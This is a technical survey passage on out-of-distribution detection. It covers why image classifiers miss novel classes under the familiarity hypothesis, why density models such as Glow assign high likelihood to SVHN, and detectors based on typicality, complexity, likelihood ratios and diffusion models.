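Suppose each feature is positive when a certain pattern appears in the image and zero otherwise. Training produces features for patterns that help identify the known classes. An object from a new class tends to contain fewer of these patterns, so fewer positively weighted features add to the logits, and the highest logit is lower than for a known class.

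Suppose a classifier computes its logit for cat by adding 2 if it detects fur, 2 if it detects whiskers and 3 if it detects pointed ears. A cat in full view gets 7. A teapot gets 0 because it has none of the three, and its spout and handle don't affect the logit because the network has no features for them. A cat with only its ears visible above a sofa gets 3, so a threshold of 4 rejects both it and the teapot. A fox has all three features and gets 7, so the same threshold accepts it as a cat.

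Several observations fit this account. Earlier researchers had noticed that images of new classes produce shorter feature vectors, which lie near the centre of the feature space, while the known classes form clusters further out. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted the features with activations above 1. Images of known classes averaged about 10 such features, and images of the other four classes averaged about 6. The difference held at all but the lowest activation thresholds.

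### What happens when the object is blurred

Fewer active features could also result from unusual backgrounds, so Dietterich and Guyer looked for features that respond to the object itself. They used PASCAL VOC, an image collection in which annotators have outlined every object. They kept images with a single object and added nearly 300,000 ImageNet photographs for training. They treated eight classes, including dogs, bicycles and trains, as known, and seven others, including cats, motorbikes and buses, as new. They made a copy of each photograph with the object heavily blurred and the background unchanged.

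For every feature j and known class k, they averaged the drop in activation that the blur caused. A drop of more than 0.02 marks a presence feature, which responds to the object. A rise of more than 0.02 marks an absence feature, which becomes more active once the object is hard to see. Each of these can have a positive or a negative weight for the class, which gives four types:

| | Positive weight for the class | Negative weight for the class |
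|---|---|---|
| Presence feature | Positive presence: blurring lowers the logit | Negative presence: blurring raises the logit |
| Absence feature | Positive absence: blurring raises the logit | Negative absence: blurring lowers the logit |

If the hypothesis is right, a new object should lower the logit much as blurring does. Most of the drop should come from the positive presence features, and some from the negative absence features.

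Dietterich and Guyer took the new image with the lowest maximum logit and compared each feature's contribution with its average for known images of the predicted class. Positive presence features, which have a positive weight and normally respond to the object, lowered the logit by 6.232, or 83% of the total drop of 7.526. Negative absence features lowered it by 1.114, negative presence features by 0.130 and positive absence features by 0.050. If the new object had lowered the logit by activating features that count against the class, the drop would have come from the negative weights, which together contributed only 1.244.

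Across all 857 new images, the positive presence features explained nearly all the variation in the score. For the images that looked least novel, the effect of these features changed sign, meaning that those new objects activated the familiar features more strongly than an average known object does. This is possibly because they share features with known objects, as a motorbike has wheels like a bicycle and a cat has fur like a dog.

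Because blurring inside the outline leaves the outline intact, the experiment might not identify a feature that responds only to an object's silhouette as belonging to the object. A low logit must also come from low contributions somewhere, most naturally from smaller positive ones. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the logit fell because the network had detected something new.

### Hidden objects and additional classes

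The hypothesis implies that hiding part of a known object should make it look new. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with the same images. The maximum logit separated clear photographs of known objects from clear photographs of new ones with an AUROC of 0.671. When they blurred the known objects, the AUROC fell to 0.540. A detector with a threshold set to accept the blurred objects would miss most of the new ones.

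This confirms the prediction but does not favour the familiarity hypothesis over its rivals. A classifier should also be less certain about an object it can barely see, so an uncertainty-based account predicts the same drop. Blurring the whole object is also a much harsher test than hiding part of a cat behind a sofa.

A more informative test added classes to the training data. Dietterich and Guyer picked 10 CIFAR-100 classes as known and 10 as new. They trained one network on only the known classes and a second on those plus the remaining 80. For both networks, they computed the maximum logit over the 10 known classes alone, so the second could not flag an image as new simply by recognising one of the extra classes. The second network's AUROC was 0.886, against 0.757 for the first.

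The hypothesis is that the gain comes from more specific features. A network can rely on fur to distinguish cats from only nine other classes, but to distinguish them from 89 others, it needs features that fewer animals share. A new animal then activates fewer of the cat features. The activations fit this explanation. With ordinary training, most features were active on 30% to 50% of known images. With the extra classes, many more were active on only a small share of the images, though 20 features were active on at least 70%.

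The 80 extra classes came from the same collection as the new ones, and some probably resembled them, so the second network might have learned features of the new classes themselves. But new images still activated fewer features than known images did, and the Mahalanobis distance, which uses all the features, improved only from 0.540 to 0.588. Both results suggest that the network became better at detecting what was missing, not that it had acquired a clear representation of what was new.

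Dietterich and Guyer compare this limitation to a 1970 experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines. The animals were later virtually blind to contours in the direction they had not seen. When an experimenter shook a rod held upright, a cat raised among vertical lines ran to play with it. When the rod was held horizontally, that cat ignored it, but it attracted the cat raised among horizontal lines.

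### Novelty that familiar features conceal

One consequence of the hypothesis is that a detector can miss a new object next to a familiar one. If a model has no concept of a fox and a fox sits beside a cat, the cat activates all the features for cat, the maximum logit stays high, and the detector accepts the whole photograph. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately. This works only if the program that finds objects also finds those it has never seen, so they also propose a detector for interesting image content of any kind.

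The second consequence is that an object from a new category goes undetected if it has enough familiar features, even when it is alone in the picture. The fox in the invented example gets the same logit as the cat because the classifier has no feature that distinguishes them.

*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* describes this as the familiarity trap and measures it on photographs of 10,000 species. The experiments use one network trained on 745 bird species and another trained on 1,501 insect species. Both start from random weights, because a pre-trained network might already have been trained on the species that count as new. All other species are sorted by their distance from the known ones in the biological classification. A new bird one step away belongs to the same genus as a known bird, while the new species seven steps away are plants and fungi.

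New species one step away are the hardest to detect. The maximum logit reached an AUROC of 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects, and averaging the logits of five networks raised these figures to 0.701 and 0.780. Using the features directly, by measuring the distance to the nearest training image, gave only 0.641 and 0.726 with the same groups of networks.

Detection improved with biological distance, except that plants and fungi were harder to detect than animals unlike birds or insects. The paper's plausible explanation is that plants often appear in the background of bird and insect photographs, so the network had learned to treat them as part of a familiar scene. The familiarity hypothesis would predict this, because the score depends on which patterns training has made familiar, not on biological distance.

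The nearest-neighbour score scales every feature vector to length 1, which discards how strongly an image activates the features. In the paper's experiments, leaving out this step improved detection of plants and fungi but worsened detection of the closest species. Weak activation may help reveal an organism that has little in common with birds, but a new bird can activate the features of its relatives at full strength.

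One way to loosen the trap is to discourage features that related species share. The paper adds classification tasks for the higher levels, such as genus and family, and penalises the network when its features make those tasks easy:

L = L_species − λ (L_genus + L_family + …)

Each term is a classification loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network must distinguish species while making genera and families hard to tell apart. A new species should then share fewer features with its relatives, and the distances between class averages did grow as predicted. With five networks, AUROC for the closest species rose from 0.701 to 0.727 for birds and from 0.780 to 0.795 for insects. However, more distant species became harder to detect, and too strong a penalty reduced accuracy on known species.

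A network trained to name species was better at detecting unfamiliar birds than a network trained to name only larger groups, whether the birds came from an unknown genus, family or order. This resembles the result with 80 extra classes, since in both cases the network has to learn finer distinctions. But the networks that were better at detection were also more accurate on familiar classes, and earlier work had found that accuracy and detection tend to rise together, so the finer distinctions may not be the only cause.

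### Normalised distances since 2025

Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, because the logit for cat weights the features that matter for cats, while the distance uses one covariance matrix for all classes and counts every feature. In their 2022 results on CIFAR-10, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.597 for the Mahalanobis distance. On a hard selection of classes outside ImageNet, the figures were 0.732 and 0.515.

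Normalised distances have since done much better. Pasarkar and Dieng compared twelve detectors, including their own, on three types of ImageNet classifier, and RMDS++ had the second-best average. The table gives the AUROC of four detectors on four OOD collections. The average also includes a fifth collection. The classes in SSB-Hard and NINCO are near OOD.

| Detector | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | Average |
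|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.709 | 0.799 | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.817 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.575 | 0.765 | 0.844 | 0.937 | 0.791 |
| RMDS++ | 0.726 | 0.861 | 0.953 | 0.893 | 0.868 |
| Vendi Novelty Score | 0.752 | 0.862 | 0.967 | 0.920 | 0.885 |

The 2022 prediction therefore does not hold for distances in general. One particular formula failed, and better formulas extract more information from the features. Dietterich and Guyer's explanation for the failure may still be right, though. They objected that variation unrelated to the classes influenced the original distance, and subtracting the distance to the overall mean reduces that influence.

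The improvement is smallest where the new classes are most similar to the known ones. On the 2022 hard selection by Vaze and colleagues, the maximum logit reached 0.732. Four years later, RMDS++ reached 0.726 on SSB-Hard, which comes from the same work, though the networks were different. Its FPR95 on SSB-Hard was 83.2%, slightly worse than the 80.6% of MSP, so most of the new images were accepted as known.

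The winning detector, the Vendi Novelty Score, comes from measures of diversity and looks at first like a different approach. It asks how much a class would gain in diversity if the new image joined it. For each class c, the method finds the main direction u_c of the normalised training features. It then computes α_c, the squared cosine of the angle between this direction and the new image's features. The average of the same quantity over the training images of the class is λ_c. For a large class, the formula that Pasarkar and Dieng use, multiplied by the class size, comes to roughly

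2 (1 − α_c / λ_c)

The score for a class is high when the image has less in common with the class than its members usually do, and low when the image's features closely match the class's main direction. The method combines the scores for the most probable classes, weighted by the classifier's probabilities, and can subtract a similar term for the whole training set. The core of the combined score therefore still measures how much of the familiar pattern is missing. A new animal whose features matched the main direction for cats would get a low score for that class, however many unfamiliar parts it had.

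This also helps explain why the method needs so little data, since a few examples are enough to estimate a main direction. With 1% of the ImageNet training images, its average AUROC was 0.890, about the same as with all of them. It was also far faster than RMDS++. Its advantage in accuracy is less certain, because the comparison comes from the method's designers and other detectors beat it on individual networks.

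### Digits and sensor noise

Distance scores can also fail on images that look nothing like the training data. In *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the everyday objects of CIFAR-100 and showed them handwritten digits. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.434 on one network, so more often than not it ranked a digit as more familiar than a CIFAR-100 image.

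One explanation for a detector missing a new category is neural collapse. Late in training, the features of each class contract towards the class mean, and most of the remaining variation lies in the few directions that separate the classes. An ordinary distance between features mostly reflects those directions. If a digit from a new category differs from known images only in the other directions, the difference is too small to affect the score.

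D-KNN splits the normalised features into the main directions and the remainder. It computes a nearest-neighbour distance in each part, rescales each distance by its usual spread on the training images, and averages the two. A small deviation in the remainder then counts as much as a large one in the main directions. On a WideResNet, D-KNN cut the FPR95 for digits from 31.3% to 2.3%.

The results on other networks are less tidy. The table gives the FPR95 for digits, in per cent:

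| Detector | WideResNet | DenseNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 100.0 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 31.3 | 1.6 | 83.5 |
| D-KNN | 2.3 | 5.5 | 54.9 |
| Maximum logit | 0.01 | 64.0 | 25.3 |
| Energy score | 0.01 | 62.9 | 19.1 |

On the WideResNet, the maximum logit and the energy score caught nearly every digit, so the network's outputs were enough to detect the new category. That fits the familiarity hypothesis, because a pen stroke on a plain background should activate few features for animals or vehicles. On the DenseNet, however, the same two scores missed more than 60% of the digits, while ordinary nearest neighbours missed 1.6% and did better than D-KNN. The hypothesis does not explain why two networks trained on the same classes differ so much.

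Neural collapse doesn't explain all of the table either. The Mahalanobis distance already divides each direction by its usual spread, so small deviations in the remainder should count fully, yet it did worst on all three networks. This is possibly because weakly activated features give a short vector that lies close to every class mean in most directions. Scaling vectors to length 1 would remove that effect. Pasarkar and Dieng report an AUROC of 0.794 for RMDS++ on the same pair of collections with ResNet-18, whereas the plain distance had 0.409 in Peng and colleagues' tests. But MSP's scores also differ between the two papers, at 0.761 and 0.947, so the networks were not alike and the comparison is weak evidence.

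Peng and colleagues also report good results on sensor noise. D-KNN reached an AUROC of 0.949 on images with added Gaussian noise, which they compare with 0.797 for MSP. However, ordinary nearest neighbours reached 0.934, so D-KNN improved on that method by only 0.015. Noise is also a covariate shift, so detecting it may reveal a faulty camera but doesn't show whether the model lacks a concept.

For ImageNet, where new classes matter more, splitting the features helped in some cases and hurt in others. The AUROC of nearest neighbours rose from 0.849 to 0.908 on iNaturalist but fell from 0.840 to 0.791 on ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to be difficult. Li and colleagues would expect this mixed result, since D-KNN has to divide the directions into two groups before anyone knows which will matter.

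Peng and colleagues also prove that the detection error approaches zero as the scores of known images become more concentrated. The proof assumes that the average scores of known and new images differ by at least a fixed amount Δ > 0. That may be reasonable for digits, but if the features of dogs coincide with those of cats, Δ is zero and the theorem does not apply.

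## Density, likelihood and typicality

The detectors discussed so far rely on classifiers, which can lose information that does not help to separate the known classes. A density model instead learns how probable inputs are, without using labels. An unusual property of an image could therefore lower its probability even if the property is irrelevant to the known classes. According to *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020), Bishop first proposed this kind of detector in 1994. His model learned four classes described by 16 features and flagged examples of a fifth class. The approach had problems when researchers applied it to whole images, which have thousands of values.

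### What a density model estimates

A density model gives each input x a density p(x), which is not the probability of x. The probability that an input falls in a region Ω comes from adding up the density over the region's volume:

P(Ω) = ∫_Ω p(x) dx

A region with a high density can still be very improbable if its volume is small enough. Training maximises the average log-likelihood, log p(x), over the training images. Papers often report bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density.

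Much of the evidence comes from normalising flows. A flow uses an invertible function f to convert an image into a vector z of the same size. The designer chooses a simple density p_z for z, usually a Gaussian, and the density of the image follows from

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The second term measures how much f stretches or shrinks volumes around x. Among other density models, PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the earlier ones, and a variational autoencoder (VAE) uses a compressed code.

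### House numbers and photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Glow assigned the house numbers a higher density than new CIFAR-10 photographs, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464, where fewer bits mean a higher density. With 3,072 values per image, the gap is about 3,300 bits, which corresponds to a density about 2^3300 times as high.

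The same thing happened with Glow trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and tested on handwritten digits (MNIST), and with PixelCNN or a VAE in place of Glow. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. A Glow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density, so the effect did not work in reverse. Images of a single uniform colour got the highest density of all.

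The explanation that Nalisnick and colleagues offer is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them. If x₀ is the shared average, q the new source and p* the training source, then approximately

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr( ∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p*) )

where Σ is the covariance of each source. Around a peak, the second derivative of log p is negative. If the new source also has the smaller variance, the product is positive and the new images get the higher average log density. As this predicts, moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both collections. The approximation is crude, but it gets the direction right in several pairs of collections.

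Caterini and colleagues (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average differently:

E_q[log p(x)] = −KL(q ‖ p) − H(q)

The KL divergence measures how badly the model fits the new source, and the entropy H(q) measures how varied that source is. A model can fit house numbers badly and still give them a high density, because their low entropy outweighs the bad fit.

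### Where samples fall in high dimensions

A Gaussian shows how a high density can go with a negligible probability. Take vectors of d = 10,000 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density is

log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2

and the densest point is the origin, where every coordinate is zero. The squared length of a random draw averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 141. The origin therefore has a log density about 5,000 nats above that of a typical draw (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). But the chance that a draw lies even half as far from the origin as usual is below 10^−1381.

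The difference arises because the volume available at distance r from the origin grows in proportion to r^9999, while the density falls in proportion to exp(−r²/2). Their product peaks at a distance of almost exactly 100, so nearly all draws lie in a thin shell at that distance.

This shell is an example of a typical set, the region where the log density is close to its average. For a model with entropy H, a batch of N inputs belongs to the typical set if

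| −(1/N) Σ_n log p(x_n) − H | ≤ ε

for some small ε. For one vector from the Gaussian, the condition becomes ½ |d − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed using this condition to detect OOD inputs, so that an unusually high density also raises an alarm. They point out that a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like a house number, despite the high density it gives them. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, started from the same mismatch between density and typicality and built a different test.

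Suppose a new source produces vectors whose coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1. Their squared length averages 6,400, so their log density is about 1,800 nats higher than usual. A detector that flags only low densities accepts these vectors, but the typicality test rejects them because this difference is about 25 times the usual standard deviation of the log density.

The test worked well on larger batches of images but less well on a few at a time. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, it flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten. Batches help because averaging reduces random variation, but all the images in a batch have to come from the same source, and a detector in use often has to classify a single image.

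New classes were much harder to detect. The test flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but shows other classes, even with 150 images per batch. When Glow had learned celebrity faces, the log densities of CIFAR images peaked at nearly the same value as those of new faces. No threshold on the log density could separate the CIFAR images from the faces, although a person could easily tell them apart.

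### An alternating vector

An input can pass both a density threshold and a typicality test and still be obviously strange. One example, under a standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions, is the vector whose coordinates alternate between +1 and −1. Each coordinate is one standard deviation from zero, which is ordinary. The squared length is exactly 10,000, the expected value, so the log density equals its average over random draws and both tests accept the vector.

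The average product of neighbouring coordinates reveals the pattern:

(1/(d − 1)) Σ_i x_i x_(i+1)

For random draws, this statistic has an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.01, because it averages 9,999 products that each have mean 0 and variance 1. For the alternating vector it is −1, about 100 standard deviations below the expected value. A detector that computed this statistic would flag the vector, but its designer would first have to think of including it.

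Both tests miss the pattern because this Gaussian's density depends only on a vector's length, which does not change when the coordinates are rearranged. Neither missing features nor too little training data explains the failure, since the input contains all the information needed to flag the vector and the model of ordinary draws is perfect.

### Regularity that the model does not explain

The alternating vector is suspicious because a short rule describes it, whereas a random draw needs thousands of separate numbers. Algorithmic information theory turns this into a quantity called randomness deficiency:

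δ(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x)

The randomness deficiency of an input x is −log₂ P(x) − K(x), where P(x) is the probability of x under the model and K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. The first term is the length of x in bits when it is encoded using the model's probabilities, so a large deficiency means that a much shorter description exists.

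This applies to the Gaussian once every coordinate is rounded to two decimals, which gives each vector a probability. The alternating vector then has −log₂ P(x) of about 86,900 bits, the same as an average draw. A program that prints alternating signs needs a few hundred bits at most, so the deficiency exceeds 86,000 bits. Random draws almost never have a deficiency this large, because the sum of 2^−K(x) over all x is at most 1, which implies that under P a deficiency of k bits or more has a probability of at most 2^−k.

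This covers every pattern that a program can express, so nobody has to think of neighbouring products in advance. But no algorithm can compute K(x) for every x, because it would have to determine which shorter programs eventually output x and which run forever. A compression program gives only an upper limit on K(x), and therefore a lower limit on the deficiency. A compressed file much shorter than the model implies is strong evidence against the model. If the file isn't much shorter, the compressor may still have missed a pattern.

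Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues built a detector on this idea in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019). They first showed that likelihood depends strongly on complexity. When they averaged patches of random-noise images into progressively larger blocks of one colour, the likelihood rose at each step. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size across their image collections was below −0.9. Replacing the model's likelihood with the compressed size would have given almost the same detection results.

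*Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) connects this pattern to Shannon's source coding theorem, which relates average code length to average negative log-probability. The theorem is about averages over the data source, so it does not determine the density of any single new image.

The score that Serrà and colleagues propose is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the compressed size and both terms are in bits per dimension. A house number has a high density but also compresses well, so subtracting L(x) corrects for its simplicity. The table gives AUROC values for models trained on CIFAR-10, with PixelCNN++ as an improved version of PixelCNN:

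| Images compared with CIFAR-10 training images | Likelihood, Glow | S, Glow | Likelihood, PixelCNN++ | S, PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

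The score S corrects the worst failure but helps much less with new classes of similar photographs. The CIFAR-10 test images in the last row are not OOD, yet S separated them from the training images with an AUROC of 0.618 on Glow. Part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 therefore probably reflects only that the images were not in the training set. On PixelCNN++, CIFAR-100 was barely easier to detect than ordinary test images.

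This is expected of a general image compressor, which exploits smooth areas and repeated patterns. A photograph of a new animal has about as many of these as a photograph of a known one. A compressor that included a model of the new animal might encode the photograph in fewer bits, but the designer would have had to supply that model beforehand.

### Likelihood ratios

S is in effect a likelihood ratio. A compressor that needs L(x) bits for an image corresponds to a model that gives the image a probability of 2^−L(x), and S compares this model with the density model. Paplhám and colleagues derived the ideal ratio, p_ood(x)/p_id(x). A density model can supply the denominator, but a designer who doesn't know the new source has to substitute something for the numerator.

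Ren and colleagues proposed a background model in 2019. They randomly altered pixels in the training images and trained a second model on the result, which should learn the background but not the objects. The score compares the two densities:

log p(x) − log p_background(x)

If large empty areas raise both densities equally, their effect cancels. Serrà and colleagues note that the cancellation requires both models to capture the background equally well. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) found that methods trained on perturbed images fail on some OOD datasets.

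Another substitute is the same model after further training on the one image under test. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes this method, likelihood regret, which Xiao and colleagues proposed. If a little extra training raises the image's likelihood a lot, the original model had not captured the image well. The method requires a separate optimisation for every input.

*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares these scores on a VAE trained on pictures of clothing. LSUN contains photographs of scenes, and KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters. The values are AUROC:

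| OOD images | Likelihood | Background ratio | Compression score | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| LSUN | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 | 0.995 |
| MNIST | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 | 0.961 |
| KMNIST | 0.630 | 0.967 | 0.629 | 0.992 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 | 0.999 |

The background ratio and the compression score both correct plain likelihood's failure on handwritten digits, but each does poorly on a case that plain likelihood handled almost perfectly. Likelihood regret did best in this comparison, though a second version of it scored between 0.589 and 0.795 on the same paper's eight collections. None of these collections contains clothing, so the results do not show whether any score would detect a new kind of garment.

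### Checking several statistics

Morningstar and colleagues combine several scores in a method called the density of states estimator, or DoSE. The name comes from statistical physics, where the density of states counts how many configurations of a system share a given value of some measurement.

The designer takes a trained generative model and computes several statistics for every training image, such as its log-likelihood and the separate terms that make it up. For each statistic T_j, the designer then estimates how often each value occurs. The familiarity score of a new image is

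Σ_j log q_j(T_j(x))

where q_j is the estimated density of the statistic's values. An image scores low if any of its statistics has a rare value, whether unusually high or unusually low. The sum treats the statistics as independent, and a second version drops this assumption by fitting a boundary around all of them together. Unlike the typicality test of 2019, DoSE is meant for single images. Morningstar and colleagues report that it outperformed other detectors that used no labels or OOD examples.

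They illustrate the idea with a 100-dimensional Gaussian. The origin looks ordinary if one checks only its first coordinate, but extreme if one checks its length or largest coordinate. In 10,000 dimensions, the same approach can detect the alternating vector because its largest coordinate is 1, while that of a random draw is usually near 3.9.

A small change defeats this check too. Take a genuine random draw, keep the size of every coordinate, and change the signs so that they alternate:

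| Vector | Squared length | Largest coordinate | Average neighbouring product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | about 10,000 | about 3.9 | about 0 |
| Origin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating +1 and −1 | 10,000 | 1 | −1 |
| Random draw with alternating signs | about 10,000 | about 3.9 | about −0.64 |

The last vector has an ordinary length and largest coordinate, and a histogram of its coordinates looks Gaussian. Its randomness deficiency is still about 10,000 bits, because one short rule replaces 10,000 random signs. A detector that uses the first two statistics accepts the vector. Only the third statistic shows the pattern, with a value about 64 standard deviations from the expected one.

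A designer can keep adding statistics, but each one can cause false alarms. With 100 independent tests that each have a 1% false-alarm rate, 63% of ordinary inputs would fail at least one. DoSE limits this problem by applying a single threshold to the combined score, and Morningstar and colleagues report that uninformative statistics did little harm. DoSE still uses only the statistics that its designer chose.

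Typicality also depends on which statistic one checks. Li and colleagues point out that the origin looks atypical by the length of the vector but typical by the average of its coordinates. Defining typicality by log density seems to settle the choice in favour of length, but only by relying on the density.

### Changing the coordinates

The density itself depends on how the data are represented. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the rule for an invertible change of coordinates f:

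p_f(X)(f(x)) = p_X(x) · |det ∂f/∂x|⁻¹

The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f pushes them together, even though the points still represent the same objects. For example, describing the vectors of the 10,000-dimensional Gaussian by distance and direction instead of by their coordinates moves the peak density from the origin to a distance of about 100.

An extreme choice of f removes all differences in density by replacing each coordinate of the Gaussian vector with the probability of drawing a smaller value. For example, 0 becomes 0.5, +1 becomes 0.841, and −1 becomes 0.159. The new vectors are uniformly distributed in a cube with sides of length 1, where the density is 1 everywhere. The origin and the alternating vector then have the same density as every random draw, and the typicality test accepts everything. Le Lan and Dinh show that such a map exists for a wide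 class of distributions, and they show how to construct a map that gives each point any chosen density.

Some researchers argue that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, whether an object counts as an anomaly should not depend on how the object is represented. A photograph of a cat shows a cat whether it is stored as raw pixels or in another invertible format. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives an example in which a change of coordinates removes the low-density region the detector would search, so the detector misses the rare signal.

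Density can still be useful despite this objection, because nobody chooses coordinates at random, and pixel values or learned features may happen to suit the task. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that designers should state such assumptions explicitly. Likelihood ratios avoid the problem because the factor |det ∂f/∂x| appears in both densities and cancels. For data with finitely many possible values, such as stored images, an invertible change of format leaves the probabilities unchanged and changes the Kolmogorov complexity by at most about the length of a conversion program. But a practical compressor may compress the data much better in one format than in another.

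### Badly estimated models

Typicality may also be the wrong explanation for the house numbers. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes the failures to errors in the models. The true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs presumably gives house numbers almost no density, so a perfect model would flag them without a typicality test.

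Even an extremely small error can have this effect. A hypothetical mixture could draw from an excellent model of house numbers with probability 2^−1000 and otherwise from an excellent model of CIFAR-10. In experiments from 2018, a Glow trained on house numbers needed 2.057 bits per dimension for new ones, or about 6,320 bits per image. The mixture would need at most 1,000 bits more per image, or about 2.38 bits per dimension in total, which is almost exactly what the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needed for house numbers. Yet the mixture would almost never generate a house number, and its likelihood on CIFAR-10 would be practically perfect.

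This calculation suggests that the two explanations are compatible. House numbers lie outside the typical set of the trained model, which is why it never generates them. They may have a high density under that model only because of a tiny error in probability. Training is unlikely to correct this error, because it hardly affects the average likelihood of the training images.

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) attributes the error to flows learning correlations between nearby pixels and general ways of transforming images, neither of which is specific to the training collection. Because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar in almost any picture, a model that relies on this regularity gives a high density to smooth images of any kind, including images of things for which it has no concept. The cause is still disputed, and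 *The Signal in the Noise* lists typicality, estimation error and the dominance of low-level features as separate explanations.

### Better densities and worse detection

Li and colleagues found in their tests that better density models are not necessarily better detectors, which suggests that estimation error is not the whole problem.

In one experiment, researchers fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class in the feature space of a ResNet-50, the density model behind the Mahalanobis distance. They then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. The likelihood of ImageNet features fell, as expected for a worse model, but the AUROC for ImageNet-OOD rose at every step. With flows of different sizes trained on celebrity faces, detection of CIFAR-10 images improved at first as the likelihood rose, then got worse.

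Their simplest example has one dimension. Familiar inputs come from N(0,1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and new inputs come from N(2,1). A detector that uses the true density ranks inputs by their distance from 0. Let X be a new input and Y a familiar one. X gets the higher novelty score when |X| > |Y|, which is the same as (X − Y)(X + Y) > 0. Both factors follow N(2,2) and are independent, so with Φ as the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1),

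AUROC = Φ(√2)² + Φ(−√2)² = 0.849 + 0.006 = 0.855

Now suppose the model wrongly places the centre of the familiar inputs far to the left. Distance from that centre increases with x over the whole relevant range, so the detector ranks inputs by x itself:

AUROC = P(X > Y) = Φ(√2) = 0.921

A centre at −5 is enough to reach this value. No detector can do better, since the ideal ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x) also increases with x. The wrong model performs better because it accepts inputs far to the left, which are rare under the familiar source but even rarer under the new one.

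The wrong model's error helps only when it happens to match the direction of the novelty, so the example does not show that designers should prefer wrong models. If the new inputs came from N(−2,1) instead, the true density would still reach 0.855, but the wrong model would drop to 0.079. The true density detects novelty in both directions, though less well in each than a model whose error matches that direction.

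In another example from Li and colleagues, half of the training images show cats of 10 breeds and half show dogs of 1,000 breeds. An accurate model of the breeds gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so dogs look much more novel than cats. This is useless for detecting animals other than cats and dogs. Li and colleagues conclude that the density should describe only the distinctions that matter for the task, so someone has to know what those distinctions are.

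### Diffusion models in 2025 and 2026

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, have not solved the problem. Their training loss approximates a bound on the likelihood, so it can serve as a novelty score. Li and colleagues tried this with a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet. The score worked reasonably well on the plants and animals of iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures.

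To see why, they added noise to images from a collection the model had never trained on and let the model restore them. It often restored the textures accurately. Like the flows, it had learned regularities that also hold for unfamiliar images. A score based on restoration error measures how well these regularities hold for an image, and they can hold even when its content is new.

*The Signal in the Noise* describes a shift from using the likelihood of the image itself to using the internal representations and mappings of generative models. Its method tests an image in the noise space, where a well-fitted model should map familiar images to vectors with independent coordinates. Each image yields thousands of coordinates, which is enough to run a goodness-of-fit test on a single image.

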